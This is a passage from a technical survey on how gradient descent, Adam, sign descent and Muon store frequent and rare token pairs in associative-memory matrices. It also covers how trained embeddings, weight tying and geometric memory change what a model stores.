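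The threshold for the next step follows from the same comparison as before. The strongest interference now comes from the most frequent remaining pair, whose frequency is proportional to k^(−a). Pair i outweighs it if i^(−a) is larger than k^(−a)/√d, which means

i < k d^(1/(2a))

Each step multiplies the number of recovered pairs by d^(1/(2a)), until that number reaches about d. From then on the combined interference of all the remaining pairs is larger than that of any single one, and the threshold becomes

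i < d^(1/a) k^(1−1/(2a))

For a = 1.5 and d = 1,024, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, this gives:

| Step | Pairs recovered | Number at d = 1,024 | Error with 100,000 pairs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d^(1/3) | 10 | 23% | 32 |
| 2 | d^(2/3) | 100 | 7% | 1,000 |
| 3 | d | 1,000 | 2% | 33,000 |
| 4 | d^(4/3) | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1,000,000 |

Later steps gain less and less, and the number of pairs approaches the limit of order d².

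The learning rates in the last column are essential because the remaining pairs have ever smaller frequencies, so later steps must be larger to give them scores of useful size. At a constant rate of 32, matching the total movement of the fourth step alone would take about 33,000 steps. The four-step schedule therefore shows how much can be learned from each gradient, but ordinary training at a constant rate would take far longer.

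The recursion is a theorem for the simplified update, but this multi-step result is a heuristic for gradient descent. According to the article, pairs near the threshold can have any probability between almost zero and one under exact training, and these probabilities depend on all the embeddings in a complicated way. The simplified gradient also leaves out the wrong outputs' embeddings, which nearly cancel when predictions are uniform but not when the model confidently predicts a wrong output. In the exact solution for two outputs, all learned pairs keep receiving writes of about 1/(2t), regardless of their frequency.

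Simulations with the exact gradient partly support the heuristic. With 100,000 pairs, a = 1.5 and increasing learning rates, gradient descent eventually recovered on the order of d² pairs. The first learning rate had to be small for numerical stability, which held back the first three steps. The schedule was also unstable for steep distributions. The article fits the growth exponent at each step only for Muon, so the values d^(2/3), d and d^(4/3) for gradient descent have less direct support.

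Gradient descent may also lose pairs it has learned. Cabannes and colleagues plotted the loss for matrices with two dimensions and two outputs. Even with three inputs, they found cases where the matrix that minimizes the cross-entropy loss gives the wrong answer for the most frequent input. Gradient descent can then learn that input early and lose it as the rare inputs' residuals begin to dominate. Such cases became the norm when the inputs greatly outnumbered the dimensions. The heuristic instead assumes a large dimension and a separate output for each input, but these cases show that lowering the loss can conflict with ranking the correct answer first when a matrix stores too many pairs for its dimension.

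### Signs that the first-step description has expired

The most direct check is to divide the current residual by its initial value, which is 1 − 1/M for a pair with one correct output. The result is the fraction of the original write that remains. It falls to half at a margin of 1.1 with two outputs and about 10.8 with 50,257. The description stops holding at different times for different inputs. In the example with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, the frequent input reaches the halfway point at t = 1.7 and the rare one at t = 15.5. An average over all examples would mostly reflect the frequent input.

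A log-log plot of margin against input frequency shows the change across the whole vocabulary. While the first-step description holds, inputs with one correct output lie on a line of slope 1. The line then bends, starting with the most frequent inputs, and a slope well below 1 among them means they have saturated. For inputs with several outputs, a better test is to compare a common and a rare input with similar conditional probabilities. Their pair weights differ at first by the ratio of their frequencies and become similar by the end.

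The cosine similarity between the trained matrix and the first write, which Im and colleagues used, responds slowly to changes in the weights. In the two-input example at t = 100, the ratio of the margins has fallen from 9 to 1.8, but the similarity is still 0.92. It would be 0.78 even if the weights became equal. A value of 0.9 is therefore compatible with weights that have lost most of their dependence on frequency. The similarity between the current gradient and the first one is more sensitive, at 0.77 for t = 100, because it leaves out the accumulated history.

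Another sign is that the matrix starts to depend on the order of the examples. Shuffling the data barely changes the matrix at first, but has a larger effect once the residuals change noticeably from one appearance of an input to the next.

Cabannes and colleagues also tracked margins in the simplified two-layer transformer, using 64 tokens and 16,384 sequences. The margins of the attention output matrix fluctuated at first, probably because several matrices were changing together. Once attention was focused on the right positions, the margins of the five plotted tokens rose at similar speeds. This resembles the late stage of the exact solution, but the output tokens in this task were equally common, so the experiment could not show whether training would overcome a large difference in frequency.

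## Adam, sign descent and Muon

Developers usually train large language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent, and since 2024 some have used the optimizer Muon for the matrices inside the transformer. Both optimizers start from the gradient, a sum of outer products weighted by frequency, but transform it before changing the weights. Adam rescales each entry of the matrix separately, while Muon rescales whole directions. Either method can remove most of the frequency weighting, but how well Adam does this depends on the coordinate system of the embeddings.

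### Adam's first step

Adam keeps two running averages for every entry of W, one of the entry's gradient g and one of g². It then changes the entry by

−η × (average of g) / (√(average of g²) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, each average contains only the current gradient. After Adam's usual correction for starting the averages at zero, the ratio is g/|g|, so every entry moves up or down by about η, however large or small its gradient is. Sign descent applies this rule on every step:

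W_new = W − η sign(∇L(W))

Theorists often study sign descent in place of Adam because it is simpler. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that Adam reduces to sign descent when the learning rate is very small. The weights then barely move between steps, so recent gradients are nearly equal, and Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square are close to their current values.

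With one-hot embeddings, the entries of the first write are the pair weights. Sign descent raises the score of y after x by η if y follows x more often than a uniform guess would predict, and lowers it by η if y follows x less often. In the ten-pair example, gradient descent gave B a margin of 0.3 and C a margin of 0.1. One sign step with η = 1 gives both a margin of 2, although B is three times as common as C.

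The sign step also discards differences in how often each output follows a given input. If X, Y and Z follow A with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, X and Y both exceed 1/3 and receive the same score. In a large vocabulary, nearly every pair that occurred gets +η and nearly every other pair gets −η. The matrix then resembles the switches of the 1969 associative net, which record whether a pair has occurred but not how often.

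Adam departs from this pattern when gradients are as small as ε, commonly 10⁻⁸. For an input that makes up one in 10,000 tokens, with 50,257 possible outputs, the centering term is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so Adam lowers the scores of outputs that never follow this input by about a sixth of η instead of the full η.

### Two pairs in different coordinates

Take two pairs with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 and orthonormal embeddings. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the centering term, so that gradient descent with η = 1 writes

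0.9 u_1 e_1^T + 0.1 u_2 e_2^T

If the embeddings are one-hot, this is the matrix [ 0.9  0 ; 0  0.1 ]. Taking the sign of each entry gives the identity matrix, so both pairs have weight 1.

If we rotate all the embeddings by 45 degrees, u_1 and e_1 both become (1, 1)/√2, and u_2 and e_2 both become (1, −1)/√2. The dot products between embeddings don't change, so gradient descent produces the same scores as before. But its write is now the matrix [ 0.5  0.4 ; 0.4  0.5 ], whose entries are all positive. Taking signs gives a matrix of ones, which equals 2 u_1 e_1^T. The frequent pair has weight 2, and the rare pair has disappeared because it was too weak to change the sign of any entry.

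A sign step can also create links that the data never contained. In the earlier example of orthogonal capitals, France was (0.6, 0.8), Japan (−0.8, 0.6), Paris (1, 0) and Tokyo (0, 1). With frequencies 0.9 for France and 0.1 for Japan, gradient descent writes [ 0.54  0.72 ; −0.08  0.06 ], and the signs are [ 1  1 ; −1  1 ]. This sign matrix gives both correct pairs a weight of 1.4, but it also links France to Tokyo with weight 0.2 and Japan to Paris with weight −0.2, so it is not a weighted sum of the two original outer products. If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, the sign matrix may not be a combination of any outer products u_y e_x^T, a form that gradient descent preserves throughout training.

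Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a larger example in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* to show that sign descent can treat even equally common facts differently. They divide the facts into blocks of three and rotate the embeddings within each block. After one sign step with η = 1, the three correct outputs in a block have scores of about 1.47, 1.01 and 1.54. For the second fact, a wrong output scores slightly higher than the correct one, so the matrix gets that fact wrong even though it is as common as the other two.

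### How Muon removes the frequencies

Any matrix G is a sum of outer products of the form

G = Σ_k σ_k a_k b_k^T

in which the vectors a_k are orthonormal, the vectors b_k are orthonormal, and the numbers σ_k, the singular values, are zero or positive. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Applied to −∇L, it writes

η Σ_k a_k b_k^T

With orthonormal embeddings and no centering, the gradient descent write Σ p_i u_i e_i^T already has this form, and the frequencies are its singular values. Muon therefore turns it into Σ u_i e_i^T, in which every pair has weight 1. The singular values don't depend on the coordinates, so rotating the embeddings makes no difference to the scores. Li, Di and colleagues prove that this also holds later in training, for both gradient descent and Muon, in the limit of very small steps. In the two-pair example, the weights are:

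| Coordinates | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| France at (0.6, 0.8) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.4 and 1.4, plus two false links | 1 and 1 |

The optimizers also differ in how they measure the size of a step. Each one takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given size, as long as the step is small. Gradient descent measures size by the square root of the sum of squared entries, sign descent by the largest entry, and Muon by the largest singular value. Under Muon's measure, once the frequent pair has reached the size limit, strengthening a rare pair in an orthogonal direction doesn't make the step larger, so Muon strengthens both pairs up to the limit.

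Centering can prevent this. With only two possible outputs, here Paris and Tokyo, the first gradient always has rank one, so Muon can only rescale the whole matrix and the two margins keep their ratio of 9 to 1. Adding a third output that never occurs brings the margins to 1.19 and 0.77. With thousands of outputs, they are almost equal.

Practical versions of Muon also equalize the singular values only approximately. Computing them exactly is slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which applies a polynomial to the matrix several times. In its classical form, each round replaces a singular value z with 1.5z − 0.5z³. Five rounds raise a singular value of 0.9 to 1.00, but raise one of 0.1 only to 0.66. They multiply a very small singular value by at most 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the rarest pairs remain weaker. Other polynomials raise small values faster.

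Wang and colleagues prove how much the transformation matters when many facts each have one of two frequencies. Suppose 200 of 1,000 facts make up 80% of the data, so each is 16 times as common as each of the rest. If gradient descent takes one step large enough to give the common facts a probability of 90%, the rare facts reach only 0.18%. With Muon, the rare facts also end up close to 90%, for any orthonormal embeddings.

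### Random embeddings and the first Muon step

A matrix with d rows and columns has only d singular values, so Muon cannot give each of 100,000 pairs its own. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues work out what happens instead when the embeddings are random. The frequent pairs dominate the largest singular values. At least half of the singular values are no larger than about d^(−a), which is roughly the frequency of the d-th most common pair. Muon raises them to 1, a factor of about d^a. Pair i then has a signal of about p_i d^a, up to a maximum of about 1, while wrong outputs have scores of order 1/√d. The correct output wins if

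i^(−a) d^a > 1/√d, or i < d^(1+1/(2a))

Gradient descent recovers a pair only if its frequency exceeds p_1/√d. Muon lowers this threshold to p_d/√d, where p_d is the frequency of the d-th pair, so it recovers d times as many pairs. At d = 1,024 and a = 1.5, the number rises from about 10 to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The error then falls as d^(−2/3) instead of d^(−1/6), so halving it requires increasing d by a factor of 2.8 instead of 64.

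Muon therefore gives roughly equal weight to the d most common pairs but still weights rarer pairs in proportion to their frequency. This avoids weighting every pair equally, which is a drawback when the data contains far more pairs than the matrix can hold.

The theorem requires a Zipf exponent above 1 and a vocabulary of at least order d^(2a+2), which is about 10¹⁵ pairs in this example. The correlation loss does not need the vocabulary condition, and simulations of the cross-entropy loss with only 100,000 pairs matched the predicted exponents. The proof uses a smoothed version of Muon that leaves very small singular values below 1. Kim and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that the exact version would do no better, because the smallest singular values limit how much any such rescaling can amplify a rare pair.

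Muon needs much larger batches to achieve this gain. A batch of B examples contains only about the B^(1/a) most common pairs, so Muon recovers the smaller of B^(1/a) and d^(1+1/(2a)) pairs. Larger batches therefore stop helping Muon at B = d^(a+1/2). For d = 1,024 and a = 1.5, this limit is about a million examples, compared with 32 for gradient descent. With batches of 32 or fewer, both optimizers recover about the same number of pairs. In simulations, their results were similar up to a batch size of about 100, after which only Muon continued to improve.

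Newton's method, which uses the second derivatives of the loss as well as the gradient, recovers as many pairs as Muon on the first step if the batch has at least about d^a examples. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of Σ p_i e_i e_i^T, among other factors. With orthonormal embeddings, this divides each pair's weight by its input's frequency, which cancels the frequency weighting.

The two methods differ when the embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that they vary more in some directions than in others. Newton's method corrects for this, but Muon does not. Kim and colleagues tested the difference by making the variance of the input embeddings fall off as a power law across directions. Muon recovered fewer pairs as the power law became steeper, while the number for Newton's method did not change. Trained embeddings may be anisotropic too, so the match between the two methods may not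 hold in real models.

### Muon over many steps

With the simplified gradient that removes recovered pairs after each step, Muon recovers

d^(2 − (1 − 1/(2a))^t)

pairs after t steps. At a = 1.5, the exponents after one to four steps are 1.33, 1.56, 1.70 and 1.80, compared with 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1.33 for gradient descent. Muon achieves this with a constant learning rate. Its lead shrinks once both methods have recovered more than d pairs, because the same combined interference then limits them.

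Kim and colleagues also ran Muon with the exact gradient on 250,000 pairs. The fitted exponents agreed with the formula, except for small a and many steps. The number of recovered pairs eventually grew roughly as d², as it had for gradient descent, so Muon's advantage in these simulations was mainly speed.

Muon also avoids the slowdown that occurs when writes shrink with the residual, because it rescales even a tiny gradient to full size. Li and colleagues prove that, for orthogonal embeddings and η = 1, the loss on each of K facts falls roughly as K e^(−t) regardless of the fact's frequency, instead of as 1/(pt).

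When the best scores are finite, as they are when some labels are wrong, Muon's full-size steps make it overshoot them and oscillate. The remaining excess loss is of order η², so training for T steps requires a learning rate η of about (log K)/T, which leaves a final excess loss at most of order ((log K)/T)². With β = 1.5 in the power law for group frequencies, halving this bound takes 1.4 times as many steps, while gradient descent needs at least about eight times as many to halve its own bound.

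Li and colleagues also compared Muon with gradient descent normalized to a constant step length. Normalization sped up gradient descent, but it remained slower and less balanced than Muon, so larger steps do not explain the whole difference. When the researchers first rotated the gradient so that each embedding lay along its own axis, sign descent matched Muon at twice the learning rate, because it raises the correct score and lowers the wrong ones. Without this rotation, which requires knowing the embeddings in advance, sign descent failed on rare facts and oscillated at a high loss.

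Li, Di and colleagues find a similar imbalance when every fact is equally common. In their task, the input contains one of S subjects and one of R relations, and the model must name the answer for that combination. When S is larger than R, each relation occurs in more examples than each subject. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subjects' part of the answer as the relations' part, up to logarithmic factors. For 64 subjects and 16 relations, both the theory and a simulation give a ratio of about 2, compared with about 1 for Muon. Under sign descent, the ratio depends on the choice of orthonormal embeddings, and one choice reverses the order of learning.

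### When sign descent beats gradient descent

Kunstner and Bach studied sign descent with one-hot embeddings, the setting where it works best. They trained a linear bigram model with squared error instead of cross-entropy and calculated how the number of steps grows with the vocabulary size V.

With a Zipf exponent of 1, gradient descent needs about ½V^(1−δ) steps to reduce the excess loss to a fraction δ of its initial value. Sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to √V, with a learning rate chosen for the length of the run. For 50,257 tokens and δ = 0.1, these formulas give about 8,500 steps for gradient descent and 260 for sign descent. Gradient descent is better if a rough solution is enough. It removes the first tenth of the excess loss in one or two steps, because a few very common tokens account for much of that loss. For large vocabularies, sign descent needs fewer steps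 when δ is below one half.

The factor √V comes from the many rare pairs. Their target scores are close to zero, so sign descent soon reaches them and then oscillates around them. This adds an error of about V(η/2)² for each input, so η must be of order 1/√V. The common pairs then need about √V steps to reach their much larger targets.

For exponents above 1, rare tokens make up less of the data, and the number of steps gradient descent needs no longer grows with V, while sign descent still needs about √V steps. Enoch and Dohmatob measured an exponent slightly below 1 on OpenWebText, which is close to the case that favors sign descent but just outside the range of the one-step theorem for Muon. In Kunstner and Bach's experiments on OpenWebText, gradient descent and sign descent both came close to the predictions for an exponent of 1.

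### What the proofs assume

All the proofs omit momentum, and most treat a single linear matrix:

| Source | Embeddings | Model and loss | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunstner and Bach | One-hot | One matrix, squared error | Power law |
| Wang and colleagues | Orthonormal | One matrix, cross-entropy | Two levels |
| Li and colleagues | Orthonormal | One matrix, cross-entropy | Large groups of equally common facts |
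| Li, Di and colleagues | Orthonormal | Attention without a softmax, cross-entropy | All facts equally common |
| Kim and colleagues | Random Gaussian | One matrix, cross-entropy | Power law with a above 1 |

If embeddings are orthonormal, there can't be more facts than dimensions. To support the assumption that they are orthonormal, Wang and colleagues measured the angles between Llama 3 8B's internal vectors for 3,000 facts and found averages near 90 degrees. But random vectors also have an average angle of 90 degrees, even when they far outnumber the dimensions, so these averages don't rule out interference.

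### Rare facts in trained transformers

Wang and colleagues tested whether Muon helps with rare facts in a transformer with 160 million parameters. They generated biographies of fictional people and trained the model to answer questions about each person's birthday, university, employer and so on. The data covered 32,768 people. One person appeared in 196,608 examples, while each of the 16,384 rarest appeared in only six. The researchers measured how often the model got the first token of the answer right. After 10,000 steps, the results for three of the rarer groups were:

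| Examples per person | Muon | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 24 | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| 6 | 98% | 26% | 13% |

All three optimizers did well on the most common people. For people with 96 examples, Muon reached 85% after 2,000 steps, while Adam was at 31% after 2,000 steps and 94% after 5,000. At least for this group, Adam could learn the facts but did so more slowly than Muon.

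To find out which matrices benefit from Muon, Wang and colleagues trained the same type of model on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. After 10,000 steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.92 with Adam alone and 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Using Muon only for the value, attention output and feed-forward matrices gave 3.59, or 94% of the improvement. Using it only for the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, gave 3.89, or 9%. Parameter count cannot explain the difference within attention, because the query and key matrices together are as large as the value and attention output matrices.

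Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the role of the value, attention output and feed-forward matrices as the model's associative memories. The fact-learning results fit this account. Using Muon only for these matrices gave 95% accuracy on the rarest people, while using it only for the query and key matrices gave 29%. But key-query matrices can also store outer products, as they do in the two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues, so the outer-product form alone does not explain why Muon helps them less.

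Kim and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to repeat pairs from earlier in the text, then tested them on equally common tokens. Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, performed similarly when the training tokens were also equally common. As the training frequencies became more uneven, AdamW's accuracy fell sharply while Muon's changed little. Muon also reached near-perfect accuracy at smaller batch sizes than AdamW or gradient descent, which did not fit the one-step theory. Kim and colleagues suggest that batch size was not the main limit in this task.

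Treating all directions equally is not necessarily ideal. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) measured what step size in each singular direction would lower the loss most. Muon's equal steps came closest to these sizes, followed by Adam's and then gradient descent's, but even Muon's were only approximately right. Learning weak patterns faster can also hurt if those patterns are misleading. Li, Di and colleagues cite experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues in which Muon made models more likely to rely on features that predicted the answer only in the training data.

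## Embeddings that are trained along with the matrix

When training updates the embeddings as well as W, the overlaps between tokens change, and part of what the model learns ends up in the embeddings instead of W.

### The gradient of an embedding

The score u_k·(W e_x) is linear in e_x as well as in W, and its derivative with respect to e_x is W^T u_k. Averaging over the data as before, one step of gradient descent changes the input embedding of x by

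Δe_x = η p(x) W^T Σ_k (p(k|x) − p̂(k|x)) u_k

The output embedding of k changes by

Δu_k = η Σ_x p(x) (p(k|x) − p̂(k|x)) W e_x

Both changes contain W, so neither embedding moves on the first step if W starts at zero. To see what happens on the second step, let

g_x = Σ_k (p(k|x) − 1/M) u_k

which is the residual-weighted sum for input x under uniform predictions. After one step W is η Σ_x p(x) g_x e_x^T. While the predictions are still nearly uniform, the second step therefore gives

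Δe_x ≈ η² p(x) Σ_x′ p(x′) (g_x·g_x′) e_x′

If the output embeddings are orthonormal, g_x·g_x′ is the probability that random successors of x and x′ match, minus 1/M. Each input embedding therefore moves toward the embeddings of inputs with similar successors and away from those of inputs with different ones.

Suppose "car" makes up 50% of the inputs and "truck" 10%, and "drives" always comes next. "Bird" makes up the other 40%, and "flies" always comes next. With orthonormal embeddings, the change for "truck" is η² times

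0.025 e_car + 0.005 e_truck − 0.02 e_bird

"Car" moves in the same direction, five times as far. The overlap between "car" and "truck" rises from 0 to about 0.05η², and the overlap between "car" and "bird" falls to about −0.2η².

Frequency affects the embedding update more than the first write to W, because it enters both through p(x) and through the pair weights in W. In a large vocabulary, the embedding of a token that shares no successors with other tokens moves by about η² p(x)², so if one such token is ten times as common as another, its embedding moves about a hundred times as far.

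The embeddings lag behind W here because W starts at zero. With the usual random W₀, the embeddings also move on the first step. For near-orthogonal embeddings of length 1 and a single learning rate, the changes to W, e_x and u_y each add about η p(x) (p(y|x) − 1/M) to the score of y after x. Freezing the embeddings therefore removes roughly two thirds of the first step's effect on that score.

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, derive a similar result for a network that sums its input embeddings and applies a nonlinear function. When all weights start very small, the largest term in an embedding's gradient depends only on how often the token occurs and which answers occur with it. Terms that involve the other tokens in the input are smaller at first but reach a similar size as the weights grow.

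This was tested on arithmetic with pairs of numbers. When the task was addition, nearby numbers shared most of their possible sums, and after 100 epochs the embeddings formed an ordered curve. For multiplication, the embeddings formed clusters such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, or 3, 6 and 12. In modular addition, where sums wrap around, each number occurs equally often with every answer. The early embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the model made no progress on the task until a more complex arrangement appeared.

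### A component that all embeddings share

Suppose every two input embeddings have the same overlap r. Each can then be written as e_x = c + f_x, where c is a shared vector of squared length r and the vectors f_x are orthogonal to c and to one another. The first write becomes

W₁ = η [ (Σ_y (p(y) − 1/M) u_y) c^T + Σ_x p(x) g_x f_x^T ]

The first term stores the overall output frequencies along c and produces the unigram term described earlier.

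A small overlap is enough for this term to dominate. At r = 0.1, the overall frequencies have a coefficient of 0.1, while an input that makes up 1% of the text has a coefficient of only 0.009 for its own successors. Under Zipf's law with a = 1 and 50,257 tokens, the most common output gains about 0.009η after every input. If an input has one correct output and that output is rare, the output gains more than this only when the input makes up more than about 1% of the text, which is true of only the eight most common tokens.

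Training can create a shared component in embeddings that start out orthogonal. A few very common outputs follow most inputs, so g_x·g_x′ is positive for most pairs, and most embeddings move toward the frequency-weighted average of all the others. This would fit Mu and Viswanath's (2018) finding, summarized in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), that trained word embeddings share a large mean vector and that their main directions of variation encode frequency. But the finding doesn't establish the cause, and the optimizer can also produce a shared component.

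Under gradient descent, the mean output embedding cannot change, because the residuals for each input sum to zero. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) proves this and shows that Adam's separate scaling of each entry lets the mean change. For a single example with h = W e_x, gradient descent adds η(1 − 1/M)h to the correct output's embedding and subtracts ηh/M from each of the others, so the changes sum to zero. A sign step adds η sign(h) to the correct output's embedding and subtracts the same vector from each of the other M − 1, so the mean moves by almost −η sign(h).

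*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the observed shift of embeddings away from the origin to this scaling. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), the shift comes from the output embeddings, not the input embeddings. A shift common to all output embeddings is harmless there in exact arithmetic because it adds the same number to every score. But many smaller models use one matrix for both input and output embeddings (weight tying), so the shift also becomes a shared component of the input embeddings and affects what W stores.

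### How far embeddings move early in training

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured this movement in OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter language model. In a version with separate input and output embeddings, the input embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to their starting values after 20,000 steps, or about 40 billion tokens. The average for output embeddings was 0.56. Most of the difference arose in the first few thousand steps. Pythia-1B showed the same pattern more strongly. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that Pythia's embeddings keep moving long after their linguistic structure has settled.

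Lopardo and colleagues attribute the faster movement of output embeddings to their direct connection to the loss. Another likely reason is that each example changes every output embedding, even if it only slightly lowers that token's score, and Adam enlarges those small changes. An input embedding gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the batch.

In tied models, the output role accounted for about 70% of the shared matrix's gradient during the first 1,000 steps. To test whether this imbalance shapes the matrix, the researchers multiplied the gradient from the input role by five. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to a separately trained input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. The changes are in the predicted direction but small, and each setting was run only once.

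Given these figures, treating input embeddings as frozen is a tolerable approximation early in training, but treating output embeddings as frozen is a poor one. Even for input embeddings, an average similarity of 0.87 allows large changes in overlap. It corresponds to a new component about half as long as the embedding, and if that component were the same for all tokens, any two embeddings would overlap by about 0.24. The averages also weight all tokens equally, so they mostly describe rare tokens, while W's largest pair weights belong to common ones.

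### Reading the matrix when the embeddings have moved

With trained embeddings, each step writes the outer product of the current u_y and e_x, so the finished matrix mixes many versions of the same pair. Projecting it onto the initial embeddings underestimates recent writes. If the similarities between the initial and current embeddings are 0.87 and 0.56, the projection would recover only about half the weight of a pair written with the current embeddings (0.87 × 0.56 = 0.49).

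Using the current embeddings doesn't restore the pair weights either, because different combinations of W and embeddings can produce the same predictions. For any invertible matrix R, replacing every e_x with R e_x and W with W R⁻¹ leaves the product W e_x, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged, but W may look completely different.

The scores u_y·(W e_x), computed from the current vectors, remain valid under any such change. Cabannes and colleagues track these scores in their analysis of frozen embeddings, where the scores and the fixed overlaps are enough to calculate every later step. When the embeddings are trained, the scores still determine the predictions exactly, but calculating the next step also requires the current embeddings and W. An experimenter can therefore use the scores to measure what the model has learned about a pair, but not how much of it is in W.

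### Storage in the arrangement of embeddings

At one extreme, the embeddings store all the information and no matrix is needed between them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call this geometric memory and contrast it with associative memory. They describe both using graphs in which each node is a token and each edge is a fact linking two nodes. An associative memory keeps arbitrary embeddings and stores the edges as outer products in W, so two nodes get a high score only if they are neighbors. In a geometric memory, the score is the dot product of two learned embeddings, and it reflects how close the two nodes are in the whole graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

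Their main test is the path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the individual edges, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also trained it to name the first node after the root when given only the leaf at the far end. They then tested it on the leaves of the remaining paths. The largest graphs had about 50,000 nodes, and with 10,000 paths a random guess is right one time in 10,000. The transformer reached up to 100% accuracy, and Mamba also succeeded.

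This result is hard to explain if the model only looks up edges. It would have to find the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on back to the start of the path. Training checks only the final answer, so getting only some of the lookups right does not lower the loss. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore expect the time needed to learn the chain to grow exponentially with its length. In the geometric account, all nodes on a path have similar embeddings, so the model only has to pick the neighbor of the root whose embedding is most like the leaf's. The measured embeddings fit this account. Leaves were closer to the first nodes of their own paths than to those of other paths, including on paths held out from the path-finding training.

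When the researchers froze the same model's token embeddings, it still hadn't learned the chain after 50,000 epochs. With trained embeddings, accuracy rose within a few thousand epochs. They call the failure preliminary evidence because it doesn't prove that a model with fixed embeddings could never learn the chain.

A transformer trained only on edges also placed leaves near their first nodes, though less clearly, so the path-finding examples alone do not explain the geometry. After further training on some paths, the transformer briefly reached high accuracy on the others before getting worse.

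### Why local facts can produce a global arrangement

The second-step formula explains how distant nodes come to have similar embeddings. If three nodes P, Q and R lie in a row with edges in both directions, Q follows both P and R in the data, so the embeddings of P and R move toward each other although no edge joins them. The next step mixes embeddings that are already mixtures, which spreads the similarity further on longer paths.

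With separate input and output embeddings, this process brings together nodes two steps apart. It does not bring direct neighbors together, because they may have no successors in common. Weight tying adds a pull between neighbors, because each node's embedding is also an output embedding and moves toward the inputs before it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report a limitation that agrees with this account. Without tying, the clear geometry disappeared from their models and the similarities between nodes were close to zero. They explain that separate embeddings give equal importance to patterns that alternate in sign from one node to the next. The path-star results may therefore apply less to large models, which often use separate embeddings.

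The preference for geometry over lookup is still unexplained. On four small graphs, such as a 15-node cycle, the same networks could fit every edge when their embeddings were frozen, so they had enough capacity for lookup. Storing a path-star graph or a cycle geometrically is not clearly more compact than lookup, because these graphs have about as many edges as nodes.

Lookup is also faster to learn. With frozen embeddings, a small network stored all the edges in two steps, while with trained embeddings the geometry took about 100 to 200 steps to appear. These counts overstate the difference somewhat because the learning rates differed. Two steps at a rate of 0.1 and 200 steps at 0.001 give the same product of steps and learning rate. But at a rate of 0.01 the geometry again took about 200 steps, which makes that product ten times larger.

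### Frozen and trained embeddings compared

Ravfogel and colleagues followed up this work with a task closer to factual recall. Each of 4,096 subjects had a randomly chosen answer for each of up to 16 relations, and a one-layer transformer had to learn every combination. They ran each experiment with trained and with frozen input embeddings.

| Test | Trained embeddings | Frozen embeddings |
|---|---|---|
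| Path-star graph, first node from an unseen leaf | up to 100% correct | failed after 50,000 epochs |
| Edges of small graphs | learned | learned, in as few as two steps |
| Dimensions needed for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Growth of that number with more subjects (8 relations) | logarithmic | power law, with exponent about 1 or ½ depending on the width of the feed-forward layer |

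The trained embeddings stored the facts. For each relation, a linear map could recover the answer from a subject's trained embedding almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with frozen embeddings. The researchers then invented new facts and built subject embeddings that encoded them. Without further training, the rest of the network answered many of the new questions correctly, so it had learned to select an answer from an embedding instead of memorizing particular facts.

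The smaller dimension moves storage from the matrices to the embedding table, so the facts don't necessarily take up less room. At 128 dimensions, the 4,096 subject embeddings contain about 524,000 trainable numbers for 65,536 facts.

The two kinds of storage also produced different errors. When the model was too small, 84% of errors with trained embeddings were answers that belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation, compared with 39% with frozen embeddings at a similar accuracy of about 57%.

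In real language models, the evidence for storage in the input embeddings is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict facts about people from the model's internal vectors at the end of each name. They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first. The average was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually past the middle of the network. Much of the structure therefore forms inside the network, partly because many names consist of several tokens. These tests show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

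Success on path-star graphs may not carry over to ordinary facts either. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on chains of facts from Wikidata, with written reasoning turned off. The models knew every individual fact but answered only 37% to 64% of questions that combined two facts from memory, and at most 12% of those that combined four or more.

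A difference between the two tasks may explain the gap. In a path-star graph, a model only needs to know which path a leaf belongs to. A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires particular relations in a particular order, and closeness between embeddings doesn't provide that. With 16 relations to choose from, an embedding would have to encode 65,536 answers per subject to answer any chain of four relations directly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model can avoid this by writing out the intermediate answers.

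### When overlap helps

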